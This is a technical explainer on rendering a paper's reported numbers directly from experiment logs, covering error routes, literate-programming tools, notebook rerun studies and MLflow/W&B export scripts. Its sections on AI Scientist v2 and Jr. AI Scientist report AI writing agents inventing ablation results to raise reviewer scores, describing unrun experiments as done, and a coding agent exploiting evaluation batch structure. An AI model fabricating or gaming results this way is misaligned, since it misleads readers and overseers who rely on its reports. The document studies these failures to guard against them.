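# Generating Reported Numbers Directly from Experiment Logs

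## How a number travels from an experiment to a paper, and where it can be falsified

A program can generate a scientific paper's reported numbers directly from experiment logs by reading the stored outputs of an experiment and writing them into the document. The author, a person or a language model, writes the surrounding prose and marks where results belong. The method grew out of literate programming, the practice of keeping an analysis and the text about it in one file. It now also appears in LaTeX templates that draw values from a database of experiments, and in AI research systems, which use language models to run experiments and write papers about them with little human help.

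For most papers, a researcher still reads a value from a screen or a file, types it into a table, and types it again in the abstract. Either copy can be wrong, and the finished paper doesn't show where the value came from. Language models make this problem more pressing because they can produce a plausible number as easily as they can copy a real one.

A *run* is one execution of an experiment with fixed code, settings and random seed. Its *log* is the machine-written record of its metrics, settings, timestamps and output files. Many laboratories keep their logs in an *experiment tracker*, software such as MLflow or Weights and Biases that stores the settings and metrics of runs and lets programs query them. A *typed number* is one that a person or a language model writes out as text, whether or not they copied it from a result. A *rendered number* is one that a program, the *renderer*, reads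 from a stored result and inserts into a *slot* in the document. *Provenance* is the recorded path from a reported number back to the run and code that produced it.

### One result, stage by stage

Suppose a team compares a new training method with a baseline. The team trains a model three times with each method, using different random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights), and measures each model's accuracy on a test set.

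| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.812 | 0.806 | 0.818 | 0.812 | 0.006 |
| New method | 0.821 | 0.799 | 0.834 | 0.818 | 0.018 |

In the first stage, measurement, an evaluation script runs the trained model on the test items and divides the number of correct answers by the total. In the second stage, the script writes the resulting accuracy to the log, ideally along with the seed, settings and code version. No finding has been drawn from these values yet.

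The next step is aggregation. The mean of the new method is (0.821 + 0.799 + 0.834) / 3 = 0.818. For the standard deviation, a script squares the differences from the mean (0.003, −0.019 and 0.016), adds the squares, divides by n − 1 = 2 and takes the square root, which gives 0.018. NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, divides by n = 3 by default, which gives 0.014. Both are legitimate statistics, so a paper has to make clear which one it reports.

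Someone then decides whether to report all three seeds or only the best one, which metric to use, and which comparison to make. The chosen value goes into a table cell as "0.818 ± 0.018". Finally, someone writes a sentence interpreting it. An honest interpretation would be modest here, because the means differ by 0.006 and the standard error of that difference is √(0.006²/3 + 0.018²/3), or about 0.011. Three seeds per method therefore give no good reason to believe that the new method is better.

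### Eight routes to a false number

A false number can enter at any of these stages. The table gives eight routes, each applied to the same comparison.

| Route | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | No run produced the reported number. | The paper gives 0.815 for the new method with one component removed, a variant that nobody ran. |
| Copying error | A real result changes while someone retypes or rounds it. | 0.818 turns into 0.881. |
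| Misattribution | A real result appears under the wrong experiment, metric, run or statistic. | 0.834, the score of the best seed, stands in the column of means. |
| Stale value | The number was correct for an earlier version of the code or data. | A bug fix and a rerun lower the mean to 0.810, but the abstract still has 0.818. |
| Selective reporting | The author chooses runs or findings by how good they look, without saying so. | The 0.799 seed disappears, and the mean rises to 0.828. |
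| False log entry | The log holds a value that no real measurement produced. | The evaluation of seed 3 crashes, and the error-handling code writes the constant 0.834. |
| Invalid measurement | The log honestly holds the output of a flawed procedure. | Test items are also in the training data, so all six scores partly measure memory. |
| Misdescription | The number is correct, but the prose is wrong about its meaning or origin. | "Significantly better over five seeds", next to a correct 0.818. |

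Any of these can happen without an intention to deceive. A researcher may drop the 0.799 seed because they sincerely believe the run went wrong, and the constant in the error handler may have been a placeholder. The effect on the reader can still be large. Dropping the weak seed raises the apparent gain from 0.006 to 0.016, and putting 0.834 in the column of means makes it 0.022.

A reader can find an invented value, a copying error or a misattribution by comparing the paper with the complete log. The same comparison exposes a stale value if the log comes from the latest code, and selective reporting only if the log includes the runs that the paper omits. It can't expose a false log entry or an invalid measurement, because the paper matches the log and the fault is in the experiment code or the data. To find a misdescription, someone has to read the sentence and know what the experiment did.

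### How AI research systems write results by default

In AI research systems, a language model usually reads the result files and types the numbers. AI Scientist v2 is a well-documented example. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system takes a broad topic, proposes ideas, writes and runs experiments and produces a complete manuscript. The researchers submitted three of the system's manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew it, as agreed with the organisers beforehand.

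The early stages resemble those of the running example. A model writes a Python script for each experiment, an interpreter executes it, and the script saves losses and metrics as NumPy files. The system then reruns the best experiment of each stage with other seeds. The default is three seeds, according to a walk-through of the source code by codepointer, in *[AI-Scientist-v2] Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*. Another script computes means and standard deviations for the figures. Up to this point, programs written by a model do the arithmetic.

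In the writing stage, a language model receives a prompt that contains the research idea, summaries of the experiments in JSON (a plain-text format for structured data), the script that drew the figures, a list of figure files, and descriptions of the figures by a model that can read images. *The AI Scientist-v2* lists a summary-report agent that runs on GPT-4o, which suggests that one language model has already reworded the results before the writing model reads them. The writing model, o1-preview by default according to codepointer, uses this material to produce the whole LaTeX file in a single pass, so it types every result that appears in a sentence or a table.

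The main safeguard for those numbers is a written instruction. Yamada and colleagues tell the model to represent the results accurately and to include none that are absent from the logs. The model then revises the paper in rounds, using warnings from a LaTeX checker, the page count, and comments on whether each figure fits its caption and the text that refers to it. No step checks the numbers in the text against the NumPy files. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a later and fuller account, describes the same arrangement, in which a reasoning model generates the LaTeX directly and then revises it. In the system's older mode, which starts from code that humans supply, a coding assistant fills in a conference template from a journal of notes on the experiments, so a model types the results there too.

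For figures, the plotting model receives the locations of the NumPy files and must write a script that loads them, so the plotted curves come from stored data. codepointer adds that the code removes the headline metrics from the summaries the plotting model sees, and counts this among four design choices that it says keep the system from fabricating citations, numbers and figures. This claim is reasonable for plotted curves but does not extend to the text. Even for figures, the prompt allows the model to copy single values from the summaries into the script.

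One of the two rejected manuscripts, on how wrong training labels affect the reliability of a model's confidence, contains both paths. Its first figure plots accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual accuracy. The sentence below the figure gives accuracy without label noise as about 85%, and Yamada and colleagues note in the margin that it should be 75%. The same paragraph gives a calibration error of up to 0.35, where the correct value is 0.23 or 0.24. The model that wrote the text may have misread a summary or supplied values typical of such experiments. It is hard to tell which from the manuscript, because a typed number has no record of its source.

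The same manuscript reports that temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfident models, reduced the calibration error slightly. The experiment code defines temperature scaling but never applies it. Yamada and colleagues think the writing model, which had access to the plans and the code, probably mistook the planned experiment for a completed one. The finding's only quantity is the word "marginally", so a rule about digits would not have caught it. The hyperparameter table also wrongly lists 100 training epochs (passes through the training data), when the experiments used 20 or 30. The other rejected manuscript, on detecting crop pests, describes a dataset of 25,126 images, but the experiments used about 2,500 because the human team had cut the data to a tenth to save time.

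The accepted manuscript had a different kind of problem. It tested networks on sums such as "3+4" and described its test items as unseen in training. But when Yamada and colleagues generated the data ten times with two operators, 1,000 training items and 200 test items, about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set. This makes the measurement invalid, and a reader could not tell from the numbers in the log.

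The 57% figure looks questionable. The printed function draws two digits from 1 to 9 and one operator, so it can produce only 162 different expressions. A training set of 1,000 random draws would cover more than 99% of them, so nearly every test item should also appear in training. About 115 distinct expressions would then appear in both sets, and dividing 115 by the 200 test items gives about 57%. If the figure was calculated this way, the audit's count is correct but its description is wrong.

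These three manuscripts are weak evidence of how often such errors occur, because the sample is small, the human team picked them as the best of several complete attempts per idea, and the models involved are now old. The published lists of limitations don't help much either. Sakana AI, which led the work, mentions hallucinations (plausible output without a basis), but its examples are inaccurate citations and duplicated figures, not wrong results. Whether AI Scientist v2 also selects its experiments by their test scores is a question for separate tests.

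### Reviewer feedback and invented experiments in Jr. AI Scientist

Invented experiments are a more serious problem than transcription errors. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, published in November 2025 by Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues at the University of Tokyo, describes a writing agent that made up whole experiments when a reviewer asked for them. The system builds on AI Scientist v2 but has a narrower task. It receives one published paper with its LaTeX source and code, tries to improve on the paper's method, and writes up the outcome. Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, does most of the programming and writing.

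After the first draft, language models acting as conference reviewers repeatedly comment on the manuscript, and the writing agent revises it after each round. The reviewers often commented that the paper lacked thorough ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one component or change one setting to see how much it contributes. The writing agent could not run experiments at this stage, and Miyai and colleagues report that it often invented the missing studies instead. The review score then went up. In the running example, a reviewer asks for the new method to be tested without one of its components, and the next draft contains a row with an invented value of 0.815.

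The reviewing model sees only the manuscript, not the result files, so it cannot tell a fabricated ablation from a real one, and either would answer its criticism. This creates an incentive to fabricate. The scores of the finished papers are consistent with this. For one of the three source papers, the human team chose a manuscript that scored 6 over others that scored 6.25 and 6.50 because the higher-scoring ones contained more false values and claims.

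Miyai and colleagues tried two remedies. They added an explicit prohibition to the agent's instructions, covering requests for new experiments or for comparisons with data it did not have, which ended with "DO NOT INVENT DATA OR RESULTS." They also supplied the real results in a fuller and more regular form, with a detailed description of each setting next to its outcome. The second measure mattered more, because even with the prohibition the agent still tended to fabricate unless it had enough correct information about the experiments.

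This evidence is useful, but it comes from a developers' report rather than a controlled trial. The report doesn't give fabrication rates with and without each measure, so the size of either effect is unknown. Plausibly, a writing agent that is expected to discuss ablations will use real results if they are available and easy to read. That would explain why providing more data helped where a ban did not, and why it helped only partly. The group's three released manuscripts came from the improved system, and the human check still found several descriptions of auxiliary experiments that never took place. These were in the analysis passages, which readers check less closely than the main results.

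Miyai and colleagues also use a program to convert the summaries of the ablation experiments into LaTeX tables, and give the agent the finished tables. They report that this greatly reduced transcription errors, though again they give no counts. This is a small step from typed to rendered numbers, but it does not stop the agent from writing about an experiment that has no table.

Other faults came from the experiments themselves. One of the source papers is about detecting images that belong to none of the classes a model knows. Evaluation code in this field conventionally feeds the model batches of images that are either all familiar or all unfamiliar. The coding agent repeatedly wrote methods that normalised the scores within each batch, which exploited this grouping even though it would be absent in real use. Performance appeared to improve, and the log recorded exactly what the evaluation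 had returned. Miyai and colleagues expect this problem to persist as coding agents get better, because recognising it takes knowledge of the field.

The stopping rule also allows selective reporting. The system modifies its method until a version beats the baseline, for up to 50 iterations. Suppose the modifications have no effect and the scores of single runs scatter evenly around the baseline's 0.812. Each attempt then has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the baseline, and the chance that at least one of five does is 31 in 32. The winning score would be a real result with full provenance, but it would mislead readers who don't know about the failed attempts.

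### What "by construction" promises

The Tokyo experience suggests that asking a language model to be honest gives partial protection at best. The alternative is to build the pipeline so that the model cannot write a result. A property holds *by construction* if the pipeline's design guarantees it under certain assumptions. A *post-hoc audit* checks a finished paper against its files, code or execution trace, and may find that something has already gone wrong.

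Let L be the log and T a template with slots, where each slot specifies a format and an entry in L (or a fixed calculation on several entries). The renderer R produces the document D = R(T, L). This guarantees that every number in a slot of D equals a stored value, or a fixed function of stored values, up to rounding. For example, a slot for the new method's mean accuracy to three decimals is filled with 0.818. If a rerun changes the log, the new mean appears the next time someone renders the document. Nobody can invent or mistype a value inside the slot. The guarantee does not cover whether the author chose the right entry for the slot or whether the sentence around it is true.

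It rests on three assumptions:

1. No typed number reaches the results. If the author remains free to write "about 0.83" in the abstract, the guarantee covers the table and leaves the abstract as it was. Number words and comparisons ("twice as accurate") belong here too.
2. The writer does not control the renderer. A model that writes both the prose and the script that fills the table can place the constant 0.834 in the script, or take the maximum of the three seeds under the heading "mean". The output is formally rendered, but the guarantee is empty.
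3. The log is authentic. A renderer passes on whatever it finds, so the constant from the crashed evaluation of seed 3 arrives in the table with perfect fidelity. This is the hardest assumption to secure in AI research systems, where a model usually writes the experiment code and through it determines what the log contains.

How far a pipeline meets these assumptions depends on who writes the log, who chooses the value that goes into each place in the paper, who writes the renderer, and what stops someone from typing a number by hand.

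In AI Scientist v2, model-written code produces the log, and the writing model chooses which values to report. No program inserts the numbers into the text, and a model writes new code to draw the figures for each paper. The only safeguard against a number the model types itself is an instruction in the prompt. Jr. AI Scientist has slightly better protection. Its coding agent writes the experiment scripts but is not allowed to execute them. The surrounding system runs them with a fixed command, which partly separates the agent from the measurement, although the agent is allowed to edit any file in its working directory. Humans wrote the program that builds the ablation tables, but the writing agent composes everything around them. Miyai and colleagues describe no program that compares the numbers in the finished text with the result files, and they conclude that a human has to make that comparison.

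## Papers that rerun their own analysis: Sweave, knitr and showyourwork!

One way to avoid typing results is to put the analysis code inside the paper and run it every time the document compiles. The idea goes back to *literate programming*, which the computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced in 1984 as a way of writing programs for people to read. A literate program is a single file that alternates between explanation and code. The *tangle* command extracts the code so that a computer can run it, and the *weave* command typesets the explanation and code together. Weaving does not run the code, so the typeset document does not include its results.

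Sweave, which Friedrich Leisch released in 2002 for the statistical language R, added that step. It runs the code during weaving and replaces it with its output (Peng, *Tooling for Reproducible Research*, 2025). Most analysts at the time finished the analysis before writing a report around the results. In *Sweave, Part I* (2002), Leisch proposed keeping the code for each table, figure and number in the report itself, so that the author can update all of them by recompiling the file.

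A Sweave file consists of LaTeX text and *code chunks*, which Sweave runs in the order in which they appear. An *inline expression*, `\Sexpr{...}`, inserts a single value into a sentence. Sweave replaces it with the value of the R code between the braces. Leisch's first example describes a dataset of 144 cats, 47 female and 97 male. All three counts come from inline expressions, so the sentence stays correct if someone adds a cat to the dataset.

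Suppose a file named `runs.csv` holds the six accuracies from the comparison of the new method with the baseline. This fragment reports the new method's result:

```
<<echo=FALSE>>=
runs <- read.csv("runs.csv")
new  <- runs$accuracy[runs$method == "new"]
m    <- sprintf("%.3f", mean(new))
s    <- sprintf("%.3f", sd(new))
@
The new method reaches a mean accuracy of \Sexpr{m} with a
standard deviation of \Sexpr{s} over \Sexpr{length(new)} seeds.
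```

The first line opens a chunk and hides its code from the reader, and the `@` ends it. The chunk selects the three accuracies of the new method, calculates their mean and standard deviation, and rounds both to three decimals. R's `sd` function divides by n − 1. Sweave then writes an ordinary LaTeX file with the values filled in, and LaTeX turns it into a PDF with this sentence:

> The new method reaches a mean accuracy of 0.818 with a standard deviation of 0.018 over 3 seeds.

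The abstract can also use `\Sexpr{m}`, but an inline expression can use only objects from chunks that come before it (Leisch and Goulet, 2026, *Sweave User Manual*). The analysis therefore has to run in a hidden chunk above the abstract.

knitr, which Yihui Xie released in 2012, works on the same principle. Xie, in *Package {knitr}*, describes it as an alternative to Sweave with a more flexible design, and it isn't limited to LaTeX. It can also store the results of slow chunks, which saves time but brings back stale values. Quarto and Jupyter notebooks are current tools of the same kind. A Jupyter notebook keeps text, code and saved output in one file, and the author runs it piece by piece. Its standard text cells have no inline expressions, so an author has to type any number that appears in a sentence.

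### A build graph for the whole paper

The results of a larger project usually come from many scripts. showyourwork!, a free tool that the astronomer Rodrigo Luger introduced in *Reproducible scientific articles* (2021), extends the method to the whole paper. It relies on Snakemake, a workflow manager, which works from a *build graph*: a record of which files each output depends on. The running example would have a graph like this:

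```
runs.csv + summarise.py  ->  mean.txt      ->  paper.pdf
runs.csv + plot.py       ->  accuracy.pdf  ->  paper.pdf
```

A change to `plot.py` makes Snakemake redraw the figure and recompile the paper, but leaves `mean.txt` alone. A change to `runs.csv` triggers both branches.

In-text numbers work the same way as figures. In an example from showyourwork!'s *Intro to Snakemake*, a script reads a cosmological dataset, calculates the age of the universe and writes it to three decimal places in a text file. A Snakemake rule lists the dataset as the input and the text file as the output. The manuscript loads the number from that file, so the author doesn't have to retype it after each change to the analysis.

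According to showyourwork's *Introduction*, a paper should be a repository that holds LaTeX files, figure scripts, rules for obtaining the data and a description of the software environment, "and nothing else". GitHub's servers rebuild the paper automatically from this repository, so a paper that compiles only on its author's laptop will fail there.

### What an author can still get wrong

Sweave and knitr prevent copying errors inside a slot, but they don't stop an author from typing a number right beside one. The author also writes the chunks, so a constant such as `m <- "0.834"` in the fourth line of the fragment would print as if R had calculated it. An author can also misattribute a number by accident. An inline expression prints only the first element of a list of values, so an author who writes `\Sexpr{new}` and forgets to take the mean would report the first seed's score, 0.821, as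 the mean.

An author can report results selectively by adding one line that drops accuracies below 0.8. In this fragment, the sentence would then end "over 2 seeds", which would give the reader a hint. If the author had typed "three" there instead, the reader would not see the change, and the author might not notice the error.

Leisch's introductory example misdescribes its model. The typed text describes a regression of "heart weight by sex and gender", but the code below it relates heart weight to body weight and sex. The number of cats is correct because the code generates it. The current manual has a similar problem in an example where R calculates a test's p-value. The sentence directly under the test, which says that ozone levels vary significantly from month to month, is typed by hand, so it would stay the same even if new data changed the p-value.

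An author can close part of this gap by letting code choose the words as well. In the running example, a chunk could print "better" only if the difference between the means exceeds twice its standard error. The difference is less than one standard error, so the chunk would print "no clear difference" instead. This works for simple verdicts but not for a whole discussion section.

A paper can also rerun and still be wrong. Peng's example is a 2006 paper by Anil Potti and colleagues on predicting how tumours respond to chemotherapy. Two statisticians, Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, reproduced its results by deliberately putting errors into the data and the analysis, which they estimated took more than 1,000 hours. Peng points out that if the paper had come with code that reran, they would only have reached the incorrect result sooner. That would still have helped, because code that reruns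 lets readers see where the errors are.

### How a cache keeps an old number

Many analyses are too slow to repeat at every compilation, so knitr offers a *cache*, which stores results from earlier compilations. The difficulty is *cache invalidation*, or deciding when a stored result is no longer valid. Xie (2018) explains knitr's rule for this. For example, a document might have two cached chunks, where the first reads `runs.csv` and the second calculates the mean.

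1. At the first compilation, knitr calculates a hash of each chunk's code and options. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. knitr runs both chunks and saves their results under these hashes. The paper prints 0.818.
2. The author fixes a bug and reruns the experiments. The accuracies in `runs.csv` now have a mean of 0.810.
3. At the next compilation, knitr hashes the chunks again. Neither chunk has changed, so both hashes match. knitr loads the saved results without opening `runs.csv`, and the new PDF still prints 0.818.
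4. The author adds the option `cache.extra = tools::md5sum("runs.csv")` to the first chunk. The hash now includes a fingerprint of the data file, so knitr reruns the chunk and reads the new accuracies.
5. The code of the second chunk is still the same, and knitr again loads the old mean. The author also has to declare that the second chunk depends on the first, or switch on knitr's automatic detection of such dependencies.

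Caching is safe only if the hash covers everything that can affect the result. By default it covers the code and the options, but a result may also depend on data files, earlier chunks, the state of the random number generator and the versions of R and its packages. The knitr cache documentation describes a case in which two cached chunks draw random numbers and the author inserts a third chunk between them that also draws random numbers. The last chunk should now start from a different random state and give a different result, but knitr keeps the old one. The documentation calls the reproducibility of that chunk "bogus" and provides a setting that fixes the problem.

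A stricter cache can rerun code unnecessarily, because even an extra space in the code changes the hash. When a chunk takes hours, an author may well prefer a cache that misses some changes. *Cache time-consuming code chunks*, a section of a handbook for R Markdown, recommends caching only individual slow chunks, not a whole document. It also gives a simpler scheme, in which the code saves its result to a file and reloads it as long as the file exists. This scheme is easy to understand but detects no changes, so the only way to force a new calculation is to delete the file.

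A build graph has the same weakness if it is missing a dependency. In the age-of-the-universe example, the script imports the calculation from a separate module, but the rule lists only the dataset as its input. Snakemake doesn't follow imports, so if the author corrects an error in that module without adding it to the rule, the paper will still show the uncorrected age. The surest protection with any of these tools is to delete every stored result and recompile before submission, which again takes as long as the full analysis.

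### Reruns of published notebooks

Jupyter notebooks add a problem because the author can run cells in any order and any number of times while variables stay in memory. Suppose the first cell loads the accuracies 0.821, 0.799 and 0.834, the second removes the lowest value, and the third prints the mean. If the author runs the second cell twice before running the third, only 0.834 remains, and the third cell prints that. If the author then deletes the second cell and saves the notebook, a reader sees three accuracies followed by a mean of 0.834. Rerunning the saved notebook from the top would give 0.818. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025), repeated or deleted cells leave gaps in the numbers Jupyter gives to executed cells, so a careful reader may notice the change. Sweave and knitr avoid the problem when the author compiles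 in a fresh session, because each chunk then runs once and in order.

Samuel and Mietchen (2024), in *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications*, collected 27,271 notebooks from code repositories linked to 3,467 biomedical papers. A program tried to install the required software for 15,817 Python notebooks, succeeded for 10,388, and ran those from top to bottom. It then compared the new outputs with the saved ones.

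In a follow-up, *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026) addressed the main cause of failure, missing or incompatible software libraries. They took 443 notebooks from the earlier collection and built an isolated software environment, called a container, for each repository. Their program also searched the code for libraries that the original researchers had not declared. In *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality*, Kashiwa, Kurdak and colleagues (2026) worked by hand instead. They picked 19 notebooks behind papers that *Nature* published in 2024 and spent up to an hour per notebook on errors that remained after the software setup.

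| Study | Notebooks tried | Ran without error | Same results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel and Mietchen | 15,817 | 1,203 (7.6%) | 879 (5.6%) |
| Samuel and colleagues | 443 | 59 (13.3%) | 15 (3.4%) |
| Kashiwa and colleagues | 19 | 2 | 2 |

Most notebooks failed before they produced any results to compare. Missing libraries were the most common cause in the biomedical study, and missing data files stopped 11 of the 19 *Nature* notebooks. Containers solved the installation errors in 64 of 96 repositories, but many notebooks then failed for other reasons, such as needing a file that existed only on the original researcher's computer. These failures show that the published material is incomplete, but the numbers in the papers may still be correct.

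Of the 1,203 biomedical notebooks that did run, 73% gave identical results. Some of the other 324 may have differed only in trivial ways, because the comparison also counted differences in cell numbering and output files. Only one of those 324 came with a list of required libraries, whereas such lists were common among the notebooks with identical results. This suggests that different library versions caused many of the mismatches. Samuel and Mietchen also mention random numbers, changing data sources and cell order.

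Cell order may matter a good deal. In an earlier study of GitHub notebooks generally, Pimentel and colleagues found that about 4% reproduced their saved results. Hossain, Brown and colleagues report in *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) that the share rose from 4.90% to 15.04% when Pimentel and colleagues later tried different cell orders.

The percentages need some caution. According to the biomedical study's abstract, all 15,817 notebooks had declared their libraries, but its results section lists only 11,818 in repositories with such declarations. The container study used the first 100 repositories in its database plus a random addition, so its lower share of matching notebooks is not evidence of a decline. Samuel and colleagues attribute some of the low scores to code that runs but gives different results, but crashes probably explain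 more of them, since 384 of their 443 notebooks hit an error. Kashiwa and colleagues stopped sampling once they found no new kinds of failure, which is sensible for listing problems but doesn't give a reliable rate.

Both automated studies compared the notebooks' new outputs with their saved outputs, but neither checked the numbers in the articles. A notebook could therefore reproduce its saved output exactly even if the article contained a copying error.

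A reader who has only the PDF can't tell whether a number such as 0.818 was typed by hand or generated by code, or whether a generated number came from a fresh calculation or an old cache. The reader has to trust that the author used the tool for every number and compiled the final version from current data. Checking this requires the source file, the data and the exact software versions, and the rerun studies suggest that a public repository often lacks at least one of these.

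### Experiments that take days

Rerunning the analysis at compile time works well for a regression that takes a second, but is impractical for training large models. Suppose each of the six training runs in the example takes two days on one GPU, the processor most machine learning experiments use. A Sweave file that trained the models would need twelve days of GPU time to compile, and another twelve after any edit to the text. The rerun studies avoided such experiments. Neither automated study provided GPUs, and Kashiwa and colleagues excluded repositories that needed special hardware. Even so, the biomedical rerun took 43 days, including interruptions.

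Retraining a model each time the paper is compiled can also change the results, even if nobody changes the code or the seeds. A GPU performs many additions in parallel, and their order can vary between runs. Each order produces slightly different rounding errors, and the differences can grow during training, so a second compilation might print 0.815 where the first printed 0.818. An author could also compile the paper several times and keep the version with the best numbers. This would be selective reporting, and nothing in the source file would reveal it.

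Researchers who write such papers therefore train the models once, save the results and let the document do only the final calculations. The Sweave fragment works this way, because `runs.csv` holds accuracies from earlier training. Compiling the paper recalculates the mean and the standard deviation but not the accuracies. The guarantee therefore covers only the calculations made from that file. Nothing in `runs.csv` shows which version of the code produced each row, or whether someone edited a row afterwards. An experiment tracker can record the code version along with the results of each run, and a template can read the stored runs from the tracker instead of recomputing them.

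## A LaTeX template filled from MLflow or Weights and Biases runs

For experiments that take this long to run, the training script sends each result to an experiment tracker once. Whenever the paper compiles, a short export script queries the tracker and writes the results to a file that LaTeX reads, so compiling takes seconds and nobody types the results by hand. MLflow is an open-source tracker that a team can run on its own server. Weights and Biases (W&B) is a commercial service.

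### What the trackers store

Databricks' *Run*, a programming reference for a hosted version of MLflow, lists a run's contents: an identifier, a status such as "finished" or "failed", settings, metrics, tags and the location of the output files. Each metric value has a timestamp and a training step. W&B's *Import and export data* describes a similar record under other names. The main difference is that W&B separates a run's *history*, the values a script logs during training, from its *summary*, which holds one value per metric.

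| | MLflow | W&B |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | parameters | config |
| Values over time | metric history | history |
| Single result | value with the latest timestamp | summary, by default the last logged value |
| Code version | source version, for runs in an MLflow Project | Git commit |
| Output files | artifacts | files and artifacts |

MLflow stores the source version for runs recorded in an MLflow Project, a standard way of packaging code. A team that doesn't use projects can have its training script log the Git commit (the identifier of a saved state of the code) as a parameter. A parameter is better than a tag because a program can log a parameter only once per run but can change a tag at any time. The commit identifies the code correctly only if the researcher committed all changes before starting the run.

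Programs can search the runs in both trackers. MLflow's *Search Runs* documents an SQL-like filter language, with conditions such as `params.batch_size = "2"` joined by `AND`. W&B accepts filters in MongoDB's query syntax.

### From the query to the sentence

In the running example, six runs exist in the tracker: three seeds of the baseline and three of the new method. The training script logged the method, the seed, the commit and the name of the study as parameters, and the test accuracy as a metric. This export script turns them into LaTeX macros, which are named pieces of text that LaTeX inserts wherever the name appears:

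```python
import statistics
import mlflow

client = mlflow.MlflowClient()
expected = [(m, s) for m in ("baseline", "new") for s in ("1", "2", "3")]

runs = mlflow.search_runs(
    experiment_names=["method-comparison"],
    filter_string="params.study = 'main' AND params.commit = '4f2a9c1'",
    output_format="list")

found = sorted((r.data.params["method"], r.data.params["seed"]) for r in runs)
if found != expected:
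    raise SystemExit(f"unexpected set of runs: {found}")

def accuracy(run):
    history = client.get_metric_history(run.info.run_id, "test_accuracy")
    if run.info.status != "FINISHED" or len(history) != 1:
        raise SystemExit(f"check run {run.info.run_id}")
    return history[0].value

with open("results.tex", "w") as out:
    for method, name in (("baseline", "Baseline"), ("new", "New")):
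        group = [r for r in runs if r.data.params["method"] == method]
        values = [accuracy(r) for r in group]
        out.write("% runs: " + " ".join(r.info.run_id for r in group) + "\n")
        for label, text in (("Mean", f"{statistics.mean(values):.3f}"),
                            ("SD", f"{statistics.stdev(values):.3f}"),
                            ("Seeds", str(len(values)))):
            out.write(f"\\newcommand{{\\{name}{label}}}{{{text}}}\n")
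```

1. The filter selects runs by study and commit. It doesn't mention accuracy, so the outcome of a run has no influence on whether the paper includes it.
2. The script compares the runs it found with the six expected pairs of method and seed. A missing seed stops the build, and so does a duplicate.
3. For each run, the script asks for the full history of the test accuracy. It stops if the run didn't finish or if the history holds anything other than one value.
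4. It calculates the mean and the standard deviation (Python's `stdev` divides by n − 1) and writes them to `results.tex`, below a comment with the run identifiers.

For the new method, the file then contains these lines, here with shortened identifiers:

```
% runs: 5c0d... 91ab... e27f...
\newcommand{\NewMean}{0.818}
\newcommand{\NewSD}{0.018}
\newcommand{\NewSeeds}{3}
```

The author loads the file at the top of the paper and writes "The new method reaches `\NewMean{}` over `\NewSeeds{}` seeds". LaTeX reports an error if the author later defines `\NewMean` again with `\newcommand`, but `\renewcommand` would replace it without an error. The comment with the identifiers doesn't appear in the PDF, so a team that wants readers to trace the numbers should also generate an appendix table of runs and give readers access to the tracker or a copy of its records.

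Even with macros, an author can misattribute a result by putting `\BaselineMean` in the new method's row. If the script writes the whole table, including the labels, the author doesn't have to place any numbers by hand. *LeaseGuard* (2026), a paper on controlling what language-model agents may do with privileged access, uses both methods. Its builder checks the records of 1,200 test cells against lists of what should exist, then regenerates the macros, tables and figures that the manuscript imports.

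The check for duplicates matters when the team fixes a bug and reruns all six experiments. In this example, the new method's mean falls from 0.818 to 0.810. If the filter still specifies the old commit, the paper keeps printing 0.818. If the filter specifies no commit, the query returns twelve runs, the script finds each seed twice, and the build stops until someone decides which runs count.

### A build that stops at typed numbers

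The macros only help if the author uses them. A second script can search the results section for digits and stop the build if it finds any:

```python
import re, sys

text = open("results_section.tex").read()
text = re.sub(r"(?<!\\)%.*", "", text)                    # comments
text = re.sub(r"\\(cite\w*|ref|label)\{[^}]*\}", "", text)  # references
text = text.replace("ResNet-50", "")                      # approved name
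typed = re.findall(r"\d[\d.,]*|\b(?:two|three|half|twice|double)\b", text)
if typed:
    sys.exit(f"typed numbers in the results: {typed}")
```

One command then runs the whole build, and each step starts only if the previous step succeeded:

```
python export.py && python check_numbers.py && latexmk -pdf paper.tex
```

If the author types "about 0.83" in the results, the check in the second step fails and no new PDF appears. The check also has to cover the abstract and the conclusion, where authors tend to repeat their main result.

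The check will also wrongly flag names such as ResNet-50, a common image model, and column widths in tables. The author can approve such cases one by one, preferably as exact strings, because a looser exception, such as any digit after a hyphen, would also let results through. A short word list catches "twice as accurate" but misses "a fifth fewer errors". The check protects well against numbers typed out of habit or haste, but an author who wants to evade it can define a macro in another file or put the number in an image.

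### Choices inside the query

The export script insists on one test accuracy per run. Many training scripts measure accuracy after every epoch instead, and the query then has to pick a value. The accuracies might look like this for the new method:

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last epoch | 0.821 | 0.799 | 0.834 | 0.818 |
| Best epoch | 0.829 | 0.827 | 0.838 | 0.831 |

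Both means come from real measurements, but the higher one overstates accuracy because its script uses the test set to choose the epoch. A fairer script chooses the epoch on separate validation data and reads the test accuracy at that epoch.

A tracker's defaults can determine which value a paper reports without anyone noticing. A standard MLflow query returns the value with the latest timestamp, or the highest one if several values share that timestamp. If a script evaluates a model three times and logs the scores with the same timestamp, the query therefore returns the best score. W&B's *Log summary metrics* explains that a line in the training script can change the summary from the last value to the minimum, maximum or mean. If only the new method's script uses that line to select the best value, the paper compares that method's best epoch with the other's last. W&B's standard history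 call returns a sample of 500 points by default, which may miss the peak of a long run. `scan_history` returns every point.

The team also has to decide how to handle failed runs. If the new method is unstable and crashes with some seeds, a routine filter for finished runs removes its worst outcomes. The team could then start more seeds until three finish, and report those three.

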